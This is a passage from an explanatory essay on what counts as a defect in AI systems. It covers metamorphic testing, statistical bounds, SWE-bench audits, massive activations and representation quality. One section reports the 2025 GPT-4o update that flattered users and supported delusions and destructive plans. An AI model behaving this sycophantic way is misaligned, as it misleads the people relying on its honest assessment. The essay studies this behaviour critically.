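Labels can also have the same gaps as the training data. Suppose the makers of the pedestrian detector set aside a tenth of a collection of street photographs for testing and train it on the rest. If the collection contains no wheelchairs, the detector can score 100% on the test and still miss every wheelchair user when it is deployed.

### Tests that need no right answer

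Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, can reveal defects even when the tester doesn't know the correct output. The tester works out how a known change to the input should affect the output, if at all, and checks whether the program behaves that way. Barr and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes *e*^*x*. Since *e*^*a* × *e*^−*a* = 1 for every *a*, the tester can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and multiply the results. If the product differs from 1 by more than rounding error, the program is wrong.

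Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because many incorrect programs also satisfy the relation. A program that computes 2^*x* by mistake passes, since 2^*a* × 2^−*a* = 1, and so does one that returns 1 for every input.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, state the general form. A metamorphic relation links a relation between inputs, *R*ᵢ, to a relation between outputs, *R*ₒ. For two inputs,

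*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

For example, if *x*₂ is a paraphrase of *x*₁, the two outputs should be the same. Cho and colleagues found that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 broke this relation. They asked it whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral", meaning that neither the sentence nor its opposite followed, but when they paraphrased the input, it answered that the sentence did follow. At least one answer had to be wrong, so the test revealed a defect without anyone having to judge which answer was correct. In this case "neutral" was correct, because the sentence claimed that a man was performing and he might have been playing at home.

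Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research, built 36 of them into a testing tool, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests reported a failure, and for some relations the rate reached 80%. They also found that the metamorphic tests caught some failures that labelled tests had missed, and put this share at 11%. These models are old now, so we can infer little about current ones from these rates.

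The false alarms are probably a more lasting problem. When the researchers checked 937 of the reported failures by hand, only about 62% were real. A paraphrase sometimes changes the meaning, and a misspelling can turn one word into another. Two acceptable answers can also differ in wording, so the tool needs a way to decide whether they are "the same". It used a score from another language model, and as Terragni acknowledges, that score becomes part of the oracle.

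Relations that require the output to stay the same can also miss defects. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels reviews as positive or negative, where replacing a word with a synonym should not change the label. A program that labels every review "positive" always passes this test.

Another substitute is to compare several systems that do the same job. Barr and colleagues call an independently written second version of a program a pseudo-oracle. With more versions, testers can hold a vote and accept only outputs that enough versions agree on. A vote among the ten digit readers imagined earlier would expose the one that misreads closed 4s. But the method depends on the versions being independent, and networks that share training data are not. If someone had labelled every closed 4 in the training set as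 a 9, all ten might well agree on the wrong answer.

An older version of the same system can also act as the oracle, as when programmers rerun old tests after a change. This catches new faults but misses any that the older version already had. Some tools infer a specification from the program's own behaviour. One tool, Daikon, runs a program many times and records conditions that held in every run, which testers can use to check later runs. Daikon often infers conditions that are wrong or irrelevant, so people have to review them, and Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people misjudged half of the incorrect ones.

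For free text, testers increasingly ask a language model to grade the output. Such a judge fits Barr and colleagues' earlier definition of a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1. If the oracle's verdicts are right clearly more than half the time, a tester can ask it repeatedly and reach any level of confidence. This works only if the oracle is that accurate on each piece of behaviour it judges. A model that is consistently biased towards flattering answers will give a flattering answer the same high mark each time, so asking again won't correct the error.

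### How many errors make a defect?

Even with a perfect oracle, a list of wrong outputs doesn't settle whether the system is defective. Suppose a pharmacy tests a model with 1,000 questions about medicines, and 30 of the answers are wrong.

A specification can include aggregate requirements, which concern a rate across many outputs. If it requires at least 95% of answers to be correct, 30 errors in a random sample of 1,000 show no defect. The model got 97% right, and a true error rate much above 4% would be surprising with a sample of that size. The specification can also include absolute requirements, which a single output can violate, such as never recommending more than the maximum safe dose. If one of the 30 wrong answers did that, the model is defective, however many other answers were correct.

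A requirement for overall accuracy can hide a pattern in the errors. Two networks might each misread 30 digits in a sample of 1,000, one making scattered errors on untidy handwriting and the other misreading all 30 closed 4s in the sample and nothing else. Both meet a 95% accuracy requirement. To treat the second as defective, the bank would need a requirement for closed 4s, which it could write only if it had thought of that case.

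Absolute requirements are difficult for a different reason. If the pharmacy's model recommends no overdose in 1,000 questions, the pharmacy has found no violation, but it hasn't shown that there will never be one. We can work out how much it has shown. Let *p* be the true rate of overdose answers, and suppose the tester draws *n* questions independently. The chance of seeing no overdose is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

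If *p* is so large that this chance falls below 5%, a clean result would be a surprise, and the tester can rule that *p* out. The largest rate that the tester can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a tester who always used this method would set the bound too low at most one time in twenty.

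| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a model answers 1,000 test questions without an error, that is strong evidence that it is at least 95% correct, but weak evidence that it never makes an error. Establishing that it never does requires either a proof or a test of every possible input.

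The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that future questions will resemble the test questions. Testers of language models often break both assumptions. If the pharmacy writes ten questions and has a computer paraphrase each of them a hundred times, it has 1,000 tests, but they may provide little more evidence than the original ten. And people trying to get a dangerous answer out of the model will not draw their questions at random from the pharmacy's list. Bernot (1991) made the general point that evaluating a set of tests requires both an oracle and some hypotheses about the program that connect passing the tests with being correct. In the rule of three, independence and resemblance are those hypotheses, and a tester can't confirm them from the results alone.

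### Is a misclassification a bug?

In ordinary software, one wrong output shows that there is a bug. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) argue in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* that a misclassification does not necessarily mean a neural network has a bug, because nobody can guarantee that a trained network will classify everything correctly. They count as symptoms problems such as numbers that grow until the arithmetic breaks down, which can usually be traced to a cause in the training set-up, such as a badly chosen learning rate.

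People who build tools to repair networks have to consider what counts as a fault. In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) present Arachne, which corrects an image classifier by changing a few of its weights without retraining it. They ask whether a network that misbehaves can be said to contain a fault, since programmers introduce the faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and its developers expected some of it. They use the word "fault" for convenience and leave the question open.

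Arachne's specification consists of pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The user supplies some images that the classifier gets wrong, *I*neg, and some that it gets right, *I*pos. The tool looks only at the weights leading into the final layer. For each one it measures how strongly a change in the weight would affect the loss (a number that grows as the outputs get further from the desired ones) and how much the weight contributes to the present output. It keeps the weights that offer the best combinations of the two. Then it searches for new values for those weights, scoring each attempt by

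fitness = (*N*patched + 1) / (Loss(*I*neg) + 1) + (*N*intact + 1) / (Loss(*I*pos) + 1)

where *N*patched is the number of wrong images now right, and *N*intact is the number of right images still right. The first half of the formula rewards repair and the second half penalises collateral damage.

Developers don't introduce these faults one by one, so nobody has a catalogue of real ones for testing repair tools. To test their tool, Arachne, Sohn and colleagues created faults by stopping training early, which left classifiers with an accuracy below 90%, and also used mistakes that remained after full training. On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Arachne reduced the most common type of misclassification by 27.5%. It also tended to disturb other behaviour less than retraining did.

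In the classifiers whose training stopped early, we know the fault came from too little training, which affected all the weights. Arachne found a few weights in the last layer that could compensate, so the experiment doesn't show that it found and fixed the fault. Sohn and colleagues caution that the weight with the greatest influence on an output need not be what made it wrong.

Whether people call an error a bug or an expected statistical miss also affects who has to answer for it. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum complained that software makers escaped blame by treating bugs as a natural hazard that nobody could help. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, argues that machine learning has made this excuse more believable, because some errors really are part of how a statistical system works. Developers even distrust a model that gets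 everything right, since it has probably memorised its training data.

They imagine a system that detects skin cancer from images, with a promised accuracy of 94%, and describe how nobody takes the blame for its errors whether or not it meets that figure. As long as it achieves 94% in use, the developers can tell any patient whose cancer it missed that they expected some misses. If accuracy then drops well below 94%, they can call the drop a bug, when the real cause may be negligence or a failure to check that the system suited its new patients.

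Cooper and colleagues are right that "statistical" can become an excuse, but the aggregate standard is still useful. If 94% accuracy is better than dermatologists manage, replacing them could save lives even though some cancers would still be missed. The standard most easily becomes an excuse when the developer alone chose the 94%, or when the misses fall mainly on one group, such as patients with dark skin. What counts as unavoidable also changes. Software makers may call certain programming errors inevitable, but the same errors can look careless once better debugging tools exist. A developer who could have measured accuracy for each skin tone, but didn't, can look careless for the same reason.

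### Tests that reject correct work

These difficulties also arise in programming, even though code either passes its tests or doesn't. AI developers have relied on such tests to measure how well their models write software, but in 2026 OpenAI audited two of the most widely used sets of programming tasks and found that the tests were often faulty.

Both sets take their tasks from real software projects. In SWE-bench Verified, each task comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 public Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. Some tests come from the original programmer's change, and others check whether the model's fix broke other parts of the code. OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks before it published the set in 2024. It had three experts review each of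 1,699 candidates and kept 500.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had stalled at around 80%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI judged 59.4% of these tasks to have serious flaws.

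The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the report never mentioned. In a task from the project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer happened to choose, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Another 18.8% of the tasks tested for features that the task description left out. For instance, a programmer on the mathematics project sympy had fixed three problems together, and the task describes only one of them but tests for all three.

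These are false alarms in Kaner's sense, and they can occur when tests replace a specification. In Petricek's dialogue, a pupil called Alpha recommends writing the tests first and treating them as the specification. By that standard, a fix that doesn't use the name `get_annotation` is defective. OpenAI's engineers could call the test flawed only because they had another standard, namely what a competent programmer would take the problem report to require.

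OpenAI examined tasks that o3 often failed, so its sample was well suited to finding tests that reject correct work but poorly suited to finding tests that accept incorrect work. Tasks with the second kind of test would mostly be among the 362 that nobody audited. If the roughly 82 flawed tasks were the only ones, they would make up 16.4% of the set, and a model that solved every other task would score 83.6%.

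Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. OpenAI identified 31 tasks that its model GPT-5.2 had solved even though they should have been almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the report didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter of that name. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions. A pass on such a task is evidence of what was in a model's training data, but weak evidence of whether it can program.

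OpenAI recommended that everyone move to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of tasks, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers judged each task independently before looking at the automated analysis.

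| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Reason for choosing them | o3 often failed them | an automated filter flagged them |
| Judged broken | about 82 | 200 (agents and a researcher); 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | at least 16.4% | 27.4%; 34.1% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The audit found that some tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the agent review, the largest gap between the two groups. This gap is a reason to be cautious about AI judges, although the engineers' verdicts are not ground truth either.

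The scores suggest that misses or memorised solutions were common. The best models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must also have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the set. It may have passed some of these by guessing an unstated requirement, but this seems unlikely to explain all of them.

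### Written standards for language models

Most of what matters in a chatbot's behavior has no test comparable to those for code. Some developers have instead described in ordinary language how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. These documents are specifications in the sense used here, but they read more like a professional code of conduct than a requirement for a braking system.

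In the notation of the first section, such a document is meant to define *f\**, the set of acceptable outputs for each input. If it doesn't mention a situation, every output is acceptable there, and no behaviour can count as a failure. If one principle requires a model to encourage a user and another forbids it to, *f\** contains no acceptable output for that input, and whatever the model does is a failure. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes, where the principles support different outputs and the reader has to decide how much weight to give each one.

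One such case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted the update to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, but users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they gave it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model had even supported delusions and destructive plans. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the term covers models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, often with overly flattering or agreeable answers. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

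OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which the company runs before release. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' impressions.

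The problem was with the tests' oracles, so more testing of the same kind would not have helped much. The rule of three is about failures too rare to appear in a sample, and this behaviour was common enough for users to notice within days. People tend to like agreement, so a flattering model will often pass a test of whether users like it. The same preference had probably shaped the model, since OpenAI thinks that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* reproduces OpenAI's admission that its evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

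OpenAI first appealed to its own intentions in calling the behaviour a defect. The model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions in ways the company had not intended, which makes the behaviour a failure under the 2004 definition. The behaviour was not a defect by the release tests, which the model passed, or by users' ratings, which were favourable. Judged by what training selected, the model was at least partly doing what the feedback had rewarded.

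OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* names honesty and transparency as principles in the company's written standard, the Model Spec. Praising a bad plan is hard to reconcile with honesty, so this failure, unlike the "Mordor" translation, broke a written principle. But no release test checked that principle well enough to reveal the failure.

The principle doesn't settle every case. OpenAI also wanted the model to be useful and supportive, and acknowledged that these qualities can have unintended side effects. A nervous beginner who shows the model a first short story may need encouragement, while someone about to spend their savings on a hopeless business needs to be told so. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI concluded that no single default could suit everyone. An auditor could easily call the worst answers from that week defects, but two auditors might disagree about many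 of the milder ones.

After the rollback, OpenAI decided to treat behaviour problems like other safety risks when it tests a model, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports. It also planned more evaluations based on the Model Spec. A tester could check for some kinds of sycophancy without deciding how good an idea is. They could give the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check that its assessment stays about the same. Like other metamorphic tests, this one can miss an error that affects both outputs equally, so a model that flatters the stranger just as much will pass.

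## Is an odd internal structure a fault when the outputs are right?

In most of the cases so far, a wrong output prompted someone to look for a fault. An auditor who starts from the inside may find something strange, such as a huge weight or a tangle of redundant neurons, in a network that has never given a wrong answer. Whether this is a fault depends on whether anything besides the outputs counts in judging the network.

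### Different weights, same function

Simple algebra makes a good case that nothing else counts. Many networks contain hidden units that apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that a unit in one network computes

3 × ReLU(2*x*)

and the corresponding unit in another network computes

0.003 × ReLU(2000*x*)

The 2000 looks alarming if most of the other weights are near 1. But when *x* is positive, both units give 6*x*, and when it is negative, both give 0, so they agree on every input. The same trick works with any positive number *c*, because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* × ReLU(*z*), and therefore

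*a* × ReLU(*bx*) = (*a*/*c*) × ReLU(*cbx*)

Here *c* is 1,000. This change is function-preserving, meaning it alters the weights but leaves every output the same. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) mentions two others, shuffling the hidden units and flipping signs. A layer of 20 units can be shuffled into about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, all of which give equivalent networks.

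By Stanley-Marbell and colleagues' definition, then, either both networks are correct or neither is. An auditor who flags only the network with the 2000 in it is reacting to how the function is written down. This is a problem for any diagnostic based on the size or spectrum of the weights.

However, the algebra assumes exact arithmetic, and real computers round. In float16, a common 16-bit number format, results above about 65,500 become infinity. If *x* is 40, the first unit computes 80 as an intermediate value and correctly outputs 240. The second computes 80,000, which overflows, so it outputs infinity. The rescaling therefore changes the function in float16. The 2000 is a latent fault if the developer promised that the network would run in float16 with inputs as large as 40, but it is harmless if the promise covered only 32-bit arithmetic.

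Coarser formats can cause a different problem. To save memory, developers sometimes store weights as 8-bit numbers, which allow about 255 evenly spaced levels. The largest weight in a group may determine the spacing. If that weight is 2000, the levels are nearly 16 apart, and a weight of 2 in the same group rounds to zero. The ordinary units around the odd one then stop working, although the odd one still works.

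### A few enormous activations

Activations in language models can be this far out of proportion. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined the hidden state, the set of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. When Meta's LLaMA2-7B processed a short sentence, the hidden state had about 40,000 values, with a median size of 0.2. At most four were vastly larger, and the largest was above 2,000. The paper calls an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

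A memory fault could easily produce a value like that. The locations also look suspicious, because the massive activations in this model always appeared in the same two positions in a token's list of numbers, and only for the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break.

To find out whether the four massive activations mattered, Sun and colleagues set them to zero where they first appeared and let the rest of the calculation continue. Perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction of a text and rises as predictions get worse, went from 5.47 to infinity on Wikipedia articles. Average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero made no difference. When the researchers instead replaced the massive activations with their average values from other texts, performance hardly changed. The model evidently depends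 on them but barely varies them, so they work like constants.

The likely reason is that an attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens it can see, even when none of them is useful. The tokens with massive activations, called attention sinks, attract most of it and contribute nearly the same thing everywhere, which lets the head have almost no effect. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that preventing the massive activations from forming in LLaMA3 8B also prevented the sinks from forming.

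*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the experiment on many more models and found that some barely depended on their massive activations. The figures below are perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
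| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The effect of zeroing the activations differed even between two sizes of the same model. It raised the perplexity of Google's Gemma-3-4B from 6.88 to 172, but that of Gemma-3-12B only from 5.49 to 5.52. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that an auditor could use to predict whether zeroing would badly harm a given model.

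If performance drops when a structure is removed, that doesn't prove the structure is sound. Anthropic's engineers made Claude's answers worse by removing a workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug. The zeroing experiment does show that some models depend on these activations, so they aren't mere debris.

Models can also learn to do without attention sinks and massive activations. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models with an added gate that can turn down a head's output, giving the head another way to contribute nothing. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the gate cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. The gated model also did better on long texts. But another redesign failed in *Massive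 Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), where small models received a separate, protected channel for their answers and the massive activations reappeared in that channel.

The side effects of massive activations matter more if developers can avoid the activations. Owen and colleagues report that activations in Gemma-3 exceeded the float16 limit, producing infinities and making fine-tuning unstable. In 8-bit storage with a single scale for the whole hidden state, LLaMA2-7B's largest activation would set the storable levels about 20 apart, so all but the hundred or so largest of the 40,000 values would round to zero. Engineers can work around this, for example by using several scales, but that adds work. By Floridi and colleagues' test, massive activations were once an unavoidable side effect, like car exhaust, and may now be closer to an avoidable one, like the scorched floor. This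 verdict assumes that someone wants to run the model in low precision.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious case for calling odd internals a fault. It compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull.

One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its position. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the program made altered copies of those pictures' networks. After many generations, one line of descent produced a skull. For the comparison, Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a copy new random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual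 training method, and the two skulls look the same.

The method's advantage is that the picture shows the network's output for every input it will ever receive, which nobody could display for a language model. Each neuron's activation can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are a patchwork, and the two sides of the face don't match until the final layer.

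Kumar and colleagues next changed one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the bred network made the mouth open or an eye wink while the rest of the skull stayed intact. Changes to the trained network smeared the face in ways that had no obvious meaning. The researchers selected the examples they printed, but they say they tried to show both networks at their best, and they published the full set.

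They call the disorder a fractured entangled representation. It is *fractured* because several unconnected mechanisms handle a regularity that one mechanism should handle, and *entangled* because mechanisms for different things interfere with each other.

The function |*x*|, which removes a minus sign, shows what fracture means on a small scale. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, build it from two ReLU units, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). One network might compute

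*k* × (ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)), with *k* = 1

and another

*a* × ReLU(*x*) + *b* × ReLU(−*x*), with *a* = *b* = 1

The two networks compute the same function. Raising *k* to 1.1 in the first makes the graph steeper on both sides and keeps it symmetric. Raising *a* to 1.1 in the second makes only the right side steeper, because the symmetry there depends on two separate numbers happening to be equal.

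This evidence is solid for small networks that draw pictures. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that large models trained in the usual way have the same disorder, and that it damages their ability to generalise, create and keep learning. Their support for this is indirect. They found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese in all three trials. That suggests it has separate mechanisms for adding different things, but an ordinary behavioural test would catch the wrong answer. The interpretability research they cite is more relevant here because it concerns correct outputs. Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule that something near 40 plus something near 50 makes about 92, and a model that played legal moves in the board game Othello relied on a large collection of local rules.

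Kumar and colleagues report that the contrast remained when they tried other axes and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. This is their reply to the objection that the disorder may come from the choice of axes, since different axes might turn a messy set of activations into a tidy one. A network can also look fragile merely because of its scaling. In the rescaling example, adding 1 to the outer weight changes the ordinary unit's output from 6*x* to 8*x*, and the rescaled unit's from 6*x* to 2,006*x*. Scaling affects how *far* the picture changes for a given nudge, but not whether the two sides of the face change together, which is the more important evidence.

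It is also unclear how much of the disorder gradient descent causes. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) kept the bred network's wiring, retrained most of its weights and got partly orderly neurons. For each picture, order peaked at a particular number of layers. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the parents. Its skull network was less fractured than the trained one, but no weight neatly controlled a mouth or an eye. Order seems to be a matter of degree, and the original skull network may be unusually orderly.

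Finally, the disorder might disappear as models grow. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake about the chickens. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have merged its separate ways of adding into one, but say it may equally have learned enough separate ways to cover the common cases. One could not tell which had happened from its answers alone.

### Could some input still turn it into a failure?

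The simplest reason to call an odd structure a fault is that some input within the system's intended use will make the system produce a wrong output. The structure is then a latent fault in the ordinary sense. This reason seems not to apply to the trained skull, because the researchers compared every pixel of the picture. It could still apply if someone wanted to draw the skull at a higher resolution, which would require the right colours between the pixels already tested.

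Most systems are not like that. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The networks scored almost equally well on ordinary test images but diverged on harder ones, such as blurred or pixelated photographs. Medical networks that examined photographs of the retina also diverged when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data. The training data and the usual test did not settle which of these networks to prefer, so the random starting point determined which one training produced. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process underspecified.

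This is the imagined case of the ten digit readers, but with real networks. A hospital that bought one couldn't tell from the test score whether it was a good one. But D'Amour and colleagues found the differences by testing the networks on more inputs, so their results don't show that the worse networks looked odder inside.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on the turn-by-turn routes of New York taxis. Given a start and a destination, the networks produced lists of turns, nearly all of them legal. The researchers then tested whether the turns fitted any coherent map. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations should be possible, but the networks often violated this rule. When the researchers reconstructed the map that the turns implied,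 it contained streets that do not exist, some of them running over others like flyovers.

Because of this, a network often could not recover when the researchers forced it off its chosen route, as a closed road would. Vafa told MIT News in 2024 that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random wandering handled detours better than those trained on efficient routes, presumably because their training data included more of the unusual situations that detours create.

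The incoherent map is good evidence of a latent fault if the system has to cope with closed roads. If it only plans routes before departure, on streets that are open, a map with imaginary flyovers may never lead to a bad route. Vafa and colleagues inferred the map from outputs and did not need to read the weights. They found an inconsistency across many answers, each of which looked fine.

One experiment does connect orderly internals with correct answers on new inputs. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers in arithmetic that wraps round at 97, like hours on a clock. Within 1,000 steps it got at least 99% of its training problems right, but for tens of thousands of steps it solved almost none of the problems it hadn't trained on. By around 79,000 steps it had learned to solve those too, a delayed success that researchers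 call grokking. Regular patterns had been forming inside the network well before its accuracy on new problems rose.

Sheppard and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, then encouraged such patterns directly. They trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. In the typical run, the first network grokked in about a twelfth as many steps. So regular internals and general competence do seem to occur together in this task. But exact arithmetic has a single rule to find, unlike most work people give to language models. Here too, a test on new problems would have exposed the fault.

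### Does the model have to survive further training?

The trained skull network may still be a poor one to build on. Developers usually fine-tune a model later to suit a customer, correct a mistake or add a skill, and the new training can damage what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If a model must keep working after such training, its behaviour after its weights change matters as well as its behaviour now, and two networks with identical outputs now can behave differently after a change.

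Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the original skull study, tested how well orderly networks withstand further training. They built a network by hand that computes |*x*| symmetrically, and trained others from scratch to compute the same function. They then fine-tuned each network on positive inputs only, lowering the slope in small steps from 1 to 0.25 and raising it back to 1. After 20 rounds, the hand-built network had become slightly worse on negative inputs, and the trained ones had become much worse.

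They did much the same with the skulls, training on only part of the picture as the mouth opened and closed. After 30 rounds, the bred network still drew a coherent face, while the conventionally trained network's picture had decayed into blotches of colour. The bred network forgot more when they added unused neurons, which at first didn't change the picture, so spare capacity seemed to make the forgetting worse.

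The comparison could have been unfair, because the open-mouthed skull came from changing a single weight in the bred network. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model produce two new targets, one with a different open mouth and one with a smaller nose. The bred network still forgot less in the end, but measured by individual pixel colours it was behind for the first 26 to 67 rounds, and some other targets they tried worked less well. Another control gives firmer evidence that the internal structure itself matters. They trained ordinary networks to draw a butterfly, with an extra penalty for treating its left and right sides differently internally. Those networks forgot 47% less than networks trained without the penalty.

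But the orderly network is not better at every kind of change. The hand-built network lost its advantage when the new target was a sawtooth wave, which doesn't share the symmetry of |*x*|. Painting an X on one side of the skull ruined the bred network along with the others. Lehman and Stanley's hypothesis therefore covers only changes that suit how a network has organised its task.

Which network is easier to modify depends on the change people want. Suppose a bank charges a fee of |*x*|, where *x* is positive for deposits and negative for withdrawals, and then decides to cut the fee to a quarter. With the orderly version, the developer changes *k* to 0.25 and both fees fall. With the fractured version, the developer might change *a* and forget *b*. But if the bank wants to cut the fee for deposits only, the fractured version makes this easy, while changing *k* in the orderly version would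 undercharge everyone who withdraws money.

In a follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and several colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their future positions well. To investigate what it had learned, they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets. The predicted forces did not fit Newton's law of gravity or any other sensible law. This would be a serious defect if the network were meant as a basis for new physics, but no defect if it only had to predict where Mars will be next month.

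Thomas (2025) raises a theoretical version of the same concern in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*. Two systems can match in everything an outsider can observe and still respond differently when someone edits a mechanism inside them. Thomas concludes that testing only the observable quantities cannot reveal errors of this kind. But whether these differences are errors depends on which edits someone expects the system to support. A developer who wants a model to survive fine-tuning would have to state that as a requirement, including roughly what kinds of fine-tuning and how much loss is acceptable.

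### Rules about the internals themselves

People can also forbid certain internal structures whatever the outputs, as aviation has done for decades. American and European regulators accept DO-178C, published in 2011 by the standards body RTCA, as a basis for approving airliner software. The standard includes a rule against dead code.

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the software's requirements and record which parts of the code the tests run. If a part never runs, they have to explain why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may be *dead*, meaning that a development error left it there, no requirement calls for it, and it cannot run in any configuration the aircraft will use. Engineers have to remove dead code and then work out what to recheck.

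A flap controller might still contain a routine for a sensor that the manufacturer no longer fits. The routine never runs. DO-178C requires its removal, even though deleting it changes no output, because a later modification might accidentally bring it back into use and because code that nobody can account for casts doubt on the process that produced it. In the 2004 vocabulary, though, the routine is hard to call a fault while it stays unused, because it causes no error.

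Whether this is a fault still depends on the documents, not only on the internals. Suppose the manufacturer sells a second version of the aircraft that has the old sensor, and a requirement for that version calls for the routine. In the first aircraft the routine is now *deactivated* code, even though no instruction has changed, and DO-178C permits deactivated code if the engineers show that it cannot run there by accident.

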